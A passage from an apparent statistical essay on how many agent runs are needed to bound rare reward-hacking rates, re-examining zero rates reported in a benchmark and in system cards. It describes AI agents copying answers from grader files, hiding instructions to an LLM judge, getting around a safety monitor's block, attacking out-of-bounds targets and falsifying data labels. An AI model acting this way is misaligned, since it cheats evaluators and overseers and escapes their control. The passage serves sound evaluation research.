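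Subtracting the false alarms works only if the tester knows the false-positive rate, f, precisely. Suppose the monitor flags six runs in 300. The estimated gaming rate is 2% if f is 1%, zero if f is 2%, and an impossible −2% if f is 3%. Because both of its methods have very high false-positive rates, METR has people review the flagged runs, which avoids this calculation.

If the monitor raises no flags, the bound of 3/(ns) holds even if the monitor is prone to false alarms. False alarms make a count of zero less likely, so the bound is, if anything, too cautious. Zero flags in 300 honest runs also puts the false-alarm rate f below about 1%. It doesn't help estimate the monitor's sensitivity s, because a monitor that never flags anything would produce the same record.

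## How many runs a claim needs

A tester who wants to show that an agent's gaming rate is below a limit L can turn the zero-count bound around and solve it for the number of runs. If no run contains gaming, the number needed at one-sided 95% confidence is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L) ≈ 3/L.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents multi-step tasks with shortcuts they might find on their own, such as a leftover file that holds the answers. Thaman puts the cost of one run at $5 to $50 on a leading model.

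| Claim | Clean runs needed | Cost at $5 a run | Cost at $50 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 5% | 59 | $295 | $2,950 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 | $1,495 | $14,950 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | $14,975 | $149,750 |

Thaman says the benchmark used only 40 task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks per model because of this cost. The prices cover only model use, not the time people spend checking transcripts.

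The counts also assume that runs are independent and that the monitor catches every case. A cautious correction multiplies the count by the design effect and divides it by the monitor's sensitivity. With a design effect of 3.7 (ten runs per task and ρ = 0.3) and a monitor that catches 65% of cases, the 299 runs become about 1,700.

Estimating a rate takes many more runs than showing that it is below a limit. McGrath and Burke calculate that a tester needs about 2,400 runs to estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.4 percentage points using the normal approximation, or 3,300 using the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a rate of 0.1% and the same relative margin, the figures are 24,000 and 34,000. At Thaman's prices, 24,000 runs would cost $120,000 to $1.2 million.

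### Allowing a case or two

A rule that a model fails if it games even once rejects many good models. With 300 runs and a 1% limit, a model whose true rate is 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. A model would need a true rate of about 0.07%, a thirteenth of the limit, to pass 80% of the time.

The tester can instead decide in advance to allow a few cases and pay for more runs. If the plan allows c cases, n is the smallest number of runs for which a model exactly at the limit would show c cases or fewer at most 5% of the time:

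Σ (k = 0 to c) C(n, k) · L^k · (1 − L)^(n − k) ≤ 0.05

For small rates, this gives upper bounds of about 4.7/n after one case and 6.3/n after two.

| Cases allowed | Runs for a 1% limit | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | At 0.2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% | 97% |

Allowing one case is good value for a developer who believes the true rate is around 0.1%. It adds 174 runs, which cost $870 to $8,700, and cuts the chance of an undeserved failure from 26% to 8%. It helps much less when a model's true rate is half the limit. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about 1,940 runs and must allow up to twelve cases.

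The tester can't start with the zero-case plan and switch to the one-case plan when a case turns up. A model exactly at the 1% limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because there would be two ways to pass.

### More tasks or more repeats

An evaluator can use 200 runs to test 200 tasks once each or 20 tasks ten times each. In Miller's variance formula for tasks drawn from a larger pool, [Var(x) + σ²/m]/T, more tasks (T) reduce the whole variance, while more runs per task (m) reduce only σ²/m, the part due to variation between runs of the same task. Miller advises adding repeats until σ²/m is much smaller than Var(x), the variance between tasks, because further repeats then achieve little. In his example, the tasks' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so σ² is twice Var(x). For a fixed number of tasks, doing two runs per task instead of one then cuts the variance by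 a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

That comparison holds the number of tasks fixed, but in agent evaluations the runs are expensive. If the tester in Miller's example used the second set of runs on new tasks instead, the variance would fall by half rather than by a third. For a fixed total of n runs on T tasks, the variance is Var(x)/T + σ²/n, so using more tasks never makes the estimate less precise.

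It matters most when the agent's gaming is concentrated in a few tasks. Each of the three agents below games 2% of its runs on average over a large pool of tasks. The table gives the chance that 200 runs show no gaming.

| How the agent games | 200 tasks, 1 run each | 50 tasks, 4 runs each | 20 tasks, 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 2% of the time | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| One task in ten, 20% of the time | 1.8% | 4.8% | 15% |
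| One task in fifty, every time | 1.8% | 36% | 67% |

The tester doesn't know which kind of agent this is, so the safe choice is to run as many different tasks as possible, once each. Repeating tasks makes sense when the claim covers only a fixed list of tasks, or when new tasks are expensive to build. If building a task costs as much as R runs, about √(R(1 − ρ)/ρ) runs per task gives the most precise estimate for a given budget. For R = 20, that is seven runs per task if ρ is 0.3 and three if ρ is 0.7.

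Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce the number of repeats, because this changes the behaviour the tester wants to measure. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its output. In one of Miller's examples, setting it to zero raises the average score from two thirds to three quarters. An agent that games a task 20% of the time at its normal temperature might never game it at zero.

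### From 300 runs to a million

Even a low bound can allow many cases of gaming if the agent is widely used. Over a million runs, a 1% bound allows 10,000 cases, and a 0.1% bound allows 1,000. Lowering the bound to one expected case per million runs would take about three million runs without gaming, at a cost of $15 million to $150 million.

Research on harmful answers by chatbots suggests how much a few attempts can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%. The 74% figure depends on a very accurate judge, though. An automatic judge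 that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests even if the model never complied.

Several methods can estimate rates too low to measure by counting. Researchers developed most of them for single answers or single words, and it is unclear how well they would work for agents.

### Running more of the tasks that invite gaming

The simplest method is to give extra runs to tasks where gaming is likely, then weight the gaming rate in each group of tasks by that group's share of the agent's work. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6% of the standard tasks but 3.9% of harder versions with the same loopholes, so the harder versions produced about six times as many cases per run. Gaming also rose sharply in chains of five steps. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step was the first that agents couldn't check themselves.

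Suppose the grader is exposed in 5% of an agent's tasks. A random sample of 300 runs would include only about 15 with an exposed grader. The tester instead does 150 runs with an exposed grader and 150 without. The agent games 15 runs in the first group and none in the second, so the estimated overall rate of gaming is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0%, or 0.5%.

Oversampling gives a much better estimate of the gaming that the tester expected, but a worse bound on the rest. The 150 clean runs on the other tasks allow a gaming rate of up to 2%. Those tasks make up 95% of the work, so they could add up to 1.9 percentage points to the overall rate. Oversampling lowers the overall bound only if the tester has good reason to think the other tasks are safer. For example, if the agent games them at most a tenth as often as tasks with an exposed grader, 300 clean runs on the exposed-grader tasks give an overall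 bound of about 0.15%. That factor of ten has to come from other evidence, such as an inspection of the tasks.

### Importance sampling

Another option is to change the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues do this with activation steering. They take the average difference between a model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of it while the model is writing. They sample answers from this unsafe version and estimate the original model's rate as

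(1/k) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where k is the number of answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of that answer under the original and the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely to write a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a case.

Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would probably contain no cases, and the upper bound would then be 0.6%, which is 60 times the true rate.

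To use the method, testers need access to the model's activations and to the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) under both versions. Outside testers often lack this access. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every kind of misbehaviour that the original can. Mixing in some of the original model ensures this in theory. But if the steering encourages an agent to edit test files, and the original model's rare misbehaviour is looking up answers, 500 samples may contain no lookups, which would make the estimate too low.

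Long runs create a further problem because the weight p/q is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 10 after 40,000 tokens. Weights then commonly differ by factors of tens of thousands, and a handful of runs determine the estimate. It would help to use a technique from Angell and colleagues, who let the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer and the original model finish it, so the later tokens cancel out of the ratio. With an agent, however, this would do little to reveal gaming that begins late in a run.

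Importance sampling can also fail by returning zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often random inputs make a small model produce a particular token, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each method 65,536 model calls and used 4.3 billion to obtain the true rates. Importance sampling over the inputs did better than activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the probability from its tail. Both did better than random sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because its search never found an input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all estimates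 with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester wouldn't know.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into several less rare ones. It needs a score that rises as the event gets closer. The computer draws a set of samples, discards those with low scores, copies the rest, and varies the copies slightly while keeping their scores above the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats the process until the samples reach the event. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round:

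P(event) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × …

If a tenth survive each time, six rounds are enough for a one-in-a-million event.

Parulekar and Liu apply this to the activations of models with one to four layers, on the benchmark from Wu and Hilton. Their method had the smallest errors for two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted more, an older activation method did better because it tends to overestimate. They present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Their activations may not correspond to any real text, and they did not test failures that develop over several steps.

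An agent's run has natural levels, such as probing the grader before gaming it. Suppose the agent probes the grader in 12 of 300 runs, and the tester saved the state of the computer at that point in each. The tester could restart from those 12 points 200 times in all. If 10 of the continuations end in gaming, the estimated rate is 4% × 5%, or 0.2%. The continuations would not be independent, because they share only 12 starting points, and the estimate would leave out any gaming that doesn't begin with a probe.

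*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) works with whole texts to study how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. The program repeatedly cuts a 100-token story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result under a rule that favours hard-to-read texts. It repeats this with stronger and weaker versions of the rule, then combines and reweights the samples to recover the model's normal distribution. With the same number of tokens, this method reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did.

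The basic version needs only the model's texts, not its token probabilities, so outsiders can use it more easily. But it took about eight million generated texts. If each new ending costs half as much as a full agent run, eight million endings would cost at least $20 million. The method also needs a measure that changes smoothly, as readability does. Gaming is usually absent from nearly all runs, and Dorman and colleagues note that for such a property one first has to construct a smoother substitute.

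### Extrapolating from the worst tasks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that some queries are much more likely than others to produce bad behaviour. They use the worst queries in a small test to predict the worst ones in a much larger deployment, as follows:

1. Estimate the probability p that each query produces the behaviour.
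2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the worst of n queries, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the worst 1% of queries have a p of at least 0.01%, and the worst 0.1% have a p of at least 1%. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. The straight line implies that it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 10%, and the worst of 100,000 about 32%.

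In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is accurate enough for a warning but not for a claim that a rate is below some limit. Jones and colleagues also assume that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

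The first step is difficult with agents. Jones and colleagues mostly read the probability of one particular sentence directly from the model, which takes a single calculation. When they had to estimate p by repeated sampling instead, they drew at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 queries. That many agent runs, at least a million, would cost at least $5 million, although a tester could save money by stopping early on tasks that show no sign of gaming. The method also can't be used when no gaming has been observed, because the score is undefined when the estimated p is zero. I also doubt that a smooth line fits gaming well, because a task may either have an exploitable grader or not. For example, o3 gamed one RE-Bench task in every run. Nor can the line predict a loophole that didn't appear in the test.

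### Kinds of gaming not yet seen

A tester who has found some gaming may still want to know what other kinds the agent might do. Thaman sorts gaming into six categories, including leaked answers, tampering with the grader and skipped steps. Suppose 300 runs contain some tampering but nothing from the other five categories. How common could the most common of those five be?

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this question for data such as bird surveys, where each sample records which species are present. With M possible kinds and a permitted error of α, a simple upper bound on the most common unseen kind is

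ln(M/α)/n.

For M = 1 and α = 0.05, this bound is the rule of three. With 300 runs, it is 1.6% for six kinds instead of 1% for one, because the sample could have missed any of the six by chance. Replacing M with the number of kinds still unseen would make the bound too low, because that number depends on the same data.

Often nobody can list all the ways to game a task. Colombi and colleagues prove that without such a list, no useful bound on the rate of an unseen kind of gaming can depend only on the number of runs and the confidence level. Their own bound also uses the average number of kinds seen per run. If 300 runs contain 15 sightings, or 0.05 per run, the bound is about 1.8%. A tester who has seen no gaming in n runs needs neither a list nor this method, because the ordinary bound of 3/n on the rate of all gaming also applies to each kind.

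A tester can also use these bounds to decide when to stop, by choosing a tolerance and testing until the bound falls below it. With the simple formula, six kinds and a tolerance of 1%, this takes 479 runs.

Colombi and colleagues tested more refined versions on simulated communities of 1,500 species, with a tolerance of 0.5%. Their rules missed almost no species above the tolerance. A common rule in ecology, which stops sampling when the species already found make up an estimated 99% of all individuals, missed about 10% of those above the tolerance in one scenario and sampled far longer than necessary in another. It could also run forever if recording errors kept creating false new species. In tests for gaming, false alarms could cause the same problem if each looked like a new kind of exploit.

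The refined bounds depend on the data, so checking them after every run raises the risk of error, as it does when comparing two models. The 95% guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to repeated checking, though Colombi and colleagues treat it as if it did. In their simulations the error rate still stayed at or below 5%, probably because the bounds are very cautious, with coverage close to 100%. The simple formula avoids the problem because it fixes the number of runs before the test begins.

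## Published zero rates re-examined

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the 13 models that Thaman tested on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, never gamed its standard tasks, though both gamed some of the harder versions. The paper gives an upper limit of 1.3% for their true rates of gaming on the standard tasks, and enough detail to work out how that limit was calculated. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, tend to give fewer numbers, but readers can still check some of their claims that gaming has fallen or stopped.

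### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark has four task families, in which agents clean data and train a model on it, search server logs for the cause of a fault, speed up a slow program, or rebuild a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which agents attempt separately or in chains where each step needs the previous step's output. Agents have 15 minutes per task and no internet access, and the prompt doesn't mention cheating or monitoring.

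Every task can be solved honestly, but the workspace also contains grading scripts and metadata that could give the answer away. Thaman says that this copies common practice and that the benchmark has no deliberately planted loopholes. In one log task, the agent has to find the IDs of certain requests in a 50 MB file, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. In one run, o3 listed the folder, found an index belonging to the grader, and copied the IDs from it in two calls. Fixed rules flag such runs from the record of commands and file accesses. A grader separately checks the answer, so a run can be both correct and gamed.

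| Model | Gaming rate, standard tasks | Gaming rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
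| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

### Where the 1.3% comes from

Each model attempted 40 task instances (ten per family) and 35 chains. Thaman counts every separate step and every chain as one observation. If each instance includes all six steps, there are 240 + 35 = 275 observations per model. The exact two-sided upper limit for zero cases in 275 is 1.33%.

The figure of 275 is inferred, because neither the paper nor its appendix gives raw counts, but the other published intervals are consistent with it. The exact intervals for 2 and 38 cases in 275 match those published for DeepSeek-V3 (0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). A further experiment compared all 13 models before and after Thaman secured the workspace. Its interval implies about 2,900 to 3,650 observations in each condition, a range that includes the 3,575 expected from 13 models with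 275 observations each.

The published percentages fit a sample of 275 less well. Two cases in 275 is 0.7%, but the paper lists DeepSeek-V3 at 0.6%. It lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.8% and GPT-4o at 0.9%, although their upper limits, also at most 2.6%, imply no more than two cases each. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper reports a rate of 0.3% on the data-cleaning family alone. One gamed run would give that rate only if the model had at least 286 runs in the family, but 275 observations over four families average about 69 each. Thaman may have weighted the results in a way the paper doesn't explain. Weighting can't change a rate of zero, but given the discrepancy, only the intervals support the figure of 275.

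The number of observations is also uncertain, because the appendix describes a separately attempted step as "a standalone task instance". If the 40 instances are 40 such steps, each model has only 75 observations, and all the published intervals are too narrow.

### 275 observations, 75 or four

Even if there were 275 observations, many of them are closely related, so the bound depends on what one counts as a unit.

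| Unit | Number | Upper limit, two-sided 95% | Upper bound, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step or chain | 275 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Instance or chain | 75 | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Kind of step | 24 | 14% | 12% |
| Task family | 4 | 60% | 53% |

The 1.3% limit is defensible for the benchmark itself. If someone reran the same 24 kinds of step and the same kinds of chain with fresh data, the two models' average gaming rate would probably be below 1.3%.

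For new tasks of a similar kind, a limit of 1.3% is too low. The ten instances of the log task that o3 gamed contain different data, but an agent that ignores the grader's index in one will probably ignore it in the others, so they are much like ten runs of a single task. If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is about 74. This is close to the count of instances and chains, so 4.8% is a reasonable limit for such tasks. A higher ρ would raise the limit towards 14%.

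The limit of 60% would be right if an agent gamed either everything in a family or nothing, but the models that do game don't behave like this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate varies only from 12.1% to 15.8% across the four families, and o3's from 7.5% to 14.5%. The limit is therefore far too cautious for work that resembles these families. But a different family could contain a kind of loophole that none of these four has, and the benchmark can't put a useful bound on gaming there.

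### Harder versions of the same tasks

The hard tasks offer the same opportunities to game as the standard tasks but take more work to solve honestly. They have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed 1.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 gamed 1.2% of the time.

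Thaman states that such increases are not significant for single models. The paper doesn't give the number of hard runs, but if it was also 275, then 1.8% is five cases. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.06 for five cases against none. Claude Opus 4.5's rate would imply about three cases, for a p-value of 0.25. Pooling the two models would bring the p-value below 0.01, but that would be misleading because they were picked for scoring zero, so a second test could only leave their rates the same or raise them.

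The better evidence is that all 13 models gamed more on the hard tasks. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen by chance about once in 8,000 times. But the models all faced the same tasks, so a few hard tasks with an especially tempting shortcut could have raised every model's rate. This makes the result less certain for other hard tasks than the p-value suggests.

The abstract suggests that training suppresses gaming in models such as the two Claudes only up to some threshold of complexity. A rate that rises steadily with difficulty could also produce these data. DeepSeek-V3's rate was about six times as high on the hard tasks as on the standard ones. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate also rose sixfold to reach 1.8%, its rate on the standard tasks was about 0.3%. An agent with that rate has a 44% chance of completing 275 independent runs without gaming. Rogero cites the return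 of gaming on harder tasks as a key finding of the benchmark but doesn't mention that the rises are not statistically significant for individual models.

### The runs that the rules didn't flag

Thaman tested the rules that flag gaming by reading 50 randomly chosen flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, in which the agent listed a folder but did not use the metadata in it. None of the unflagged runs contained gaming.

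By the rule of three, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain gaming that the rules missed, which is large compared with the table's average rate of 4.6%. If the rules flagged 4.6% of runs, 94% of those flags were correct, and 5.8% of unflagged runs (the exact bound) were missed cases, then the rules caught only about 44% of all gaming. At that sensitivity, the zero scorers' limit of 1.3% would become 3%, and the limit of 4.8% would become 11%. Fifty transcripts are too few to rule this out, though nothing suggests that the rules are this poor. Showing that fewer than 1% of unflagged runs are misses would take about 300 transcripts with no misses among them.

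The paper reports a "false-positive rate" of 6%, meaning the share of flags that were wrong, but the term usually means the share of honest runs that were flagged. If the rules flagged 6% of honest runs, each of the two Claude 4.5 models would have had about 16 false alarms in 275 observations, but neither had any. The share of honest runs flagged must therefore be much lower, at least for these models.

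### The gap that remains

DeepSeek-R1-Zero clearly games more than the two models with zero rates, even with the smaller sample of 75 units. At that size, its rate of 13.9% corresponds to about ten cases. The exact interval for 10 in 75 is 6.6% to 23.2%, entirely above the interval of 0% to 4.8% for 0 in 75, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.001. Missed cases could explain the gap only if the rules missed most of the Claude models' gaming but detected DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

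The counts near the bottom of the table are too small to separate the models. Thaman puts the two Claude 4.5 models in a "near-zero" tier and DeepSeek-V3 in a "low" one, and describes a clean separation between tiers, but comparing two cases in 275 with none gives a p-value of 0.50. The low tier does differ from the high one, which starts at o1, but the gap looks cleaner than it is because the tiers leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed 11 of 275, its interval is 2.0% to 7.0%, which overlaps both tiers.

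Thaman deserves credit for making these checks possible by reporting exact confidence intervals. Readers could not have recovered the sample size from percentages alone. The paper also uses Fisher's test, warns against reading much into small differences when intervals overlap, and describes its rates as lower bounds because some gaming may have gone undetected.

### "Lower rates than all our previous models"

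Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes a test that uses coding tasks with no honest solution. The text reports that the new model "hacks at lower rates than all our previous models", while the chart's caption has "slightly lower". The text doesn't include the number of tasks or runs.

*Section 4a*, a page from an online guide to the system card, gives the rates in the chart. Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of the time and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, 45.0%. With a prompt that discouraged gaming, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. All four are multiples of 2.5%, so there were plausibly 40 attempts per model in each condition. In that case, neither fall from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is significant: the counts fell from 18 to 15 without the prompt (p = 0.65) and from 15 to 8 with it (p = 0.14). If there were 80 attempts, the fall with the prompt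 would be significant (p = 0.02), but the fall without it still wouldn't be. The caption's wording fits this evidence better than the text's.

Anthropic's claim about tasks on a graphical desktop is better supported. These tasks are impossible too. For example, the user may ask the agent to forward an email that doesn't exist, and an agent that games the task writes the email itself. *Reward Hacking*, another page of the same guide, reports that with a prompt against such behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 3.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 31.6%. The smallest samples that could produce these percentages are 1 in 26 and 6 in 19. Even with samples that small, the difference has a p-value of 0.03, and larger samples with the same rates would be stronger evidence. The difference is therefore statistically significant even though the counts are missing, provided that the attempts were roughly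 independent.

The system card also contains a count that fell to zero. An earlier version of the model was working on a coding task in which a second language model accepted or rejected its submissions. After several rejections, it tried to hide instructions to the judge in its work. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such cases during early internal use, and its monitoring found none in the final version. Without the number of tasks each version attempted, readers cannot calculate a bound. It is also unclear whether the rate fell. If both versions did the same amount of work, the earlier one would need at least six cases for the difference to be significant, and "fewer than ten" could mean five or fewer.

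Anthropic could also measure some rare gaming during training, because it had far more data. It reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and reports that in about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download something that would shortcut its task. At that rate, the transcripts would contain at least a hundred such attempts, while a test of 50 runs would show none more than 97% of the time.

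### From 55% to none

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more striking zero. The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI hid a second flag in the infrastructure around the test, where it was easier to reach but out of bounds. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden location in 55.4% of runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

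The text doesn't give the number of runs, but Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of them, and a share that rounds to 1.3% requires at least 75 runs. If the runs were independent, the one-sided upper bound on Astra's attack rate is therefore 3.9% or lower. Even at 3.9%, Astra would attack these planted locations far less often than Sol.

The bound applies to very little else, because the test has only two planted services. Treating each service as one unit gives an upper bound of 78% for services of other kinds. OpenAI similarly warns that the zero provides limited evidence about other tasks. Six days after publishing the card, it expanded its discussion of what an absence of failures can show.

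Astra made no attacks in one hacking test but many in another from the same card. For the second test, the UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, with an exact interval of 0.05% to 1.4%. The institute notes that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

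### Smaller zeros in the same system card

Another OpenAI test records whether an agent tries to get around a safety monitor's decision to block one of its commands. This is closer to evading oversight than to gaming a score, but the same statistical methods apply. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Most of Sol's attempts were simple retries of a similar command. It exploited a badly configured monitor in only 0.3% of runs.

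A rate of 0.3% is only possible with at least 286 runs. If each model had 286 runs, the overall count fell from about 14 to none, which is strong evidence of improvement. But the count for the more serious behaviour fell from one to none, which could easily be chance. A fall to zero would be significant only if Sol had produced at least six cases, and at a rate of 0.3% that would take more than 1,700 runs.

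One zero in the card's table of workplace tests appears to be due to chance. Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without a policy telling it when to ask the user for confirmation, and 0.3% with the policy. An instruction to ask first is unlikely to make an agent more disruptive. More likely, both true rates are small and a case or two happened to occur in the tests with the policy.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, ran enough trials to avoid a misleading zero. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification if it had run Astra only 100 times. The exact interval for Astra's rate, 0.10% to 0.27%, is narrow but applies only to this task. Apollo doesn't regard low rates in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment,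 because Astra often wrote that it might be in a test and the testing period was short.

### A fall that the sample supports

OpenAI's best-supported claim is that Astra was flagged for severe misbehaviour less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than that it had a zero rate. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both models continue each one from the same point, with another language model simulating the tools. A monitor graded each continuation for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above and Astra received 34, which OpenAI describes as roughly half as many.

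With one run per task for each model, chance would produce a split as uneven as 73 to 34 about twice in 10,000. The ratio of the two rates is 0.47, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.70, so the data support a reduction of at least 30%. Some tasks presumably came from the same people or projects, and this clustering could weaken the evidence, but the interval would include no change only if the design effect were at least about 3.5.

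In the same data, neither model received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Zero flags in 54,218 tasks gives a one-sided upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such plans, counting only those that the monitor would recognise.

These counts cover many kinds of misbehaviour. Flags for reward hacking also became less common, but the text gives no separate figure for them. GPT-5.6 Sol is an easy model to improve on, because METR had found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same agent software.

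The monitor is a bigger concern than the sample size. It assessed behaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. If the monitor's detection rate for serious cases was less than half as high for Astra as for Sol, that alone could explain the fall.
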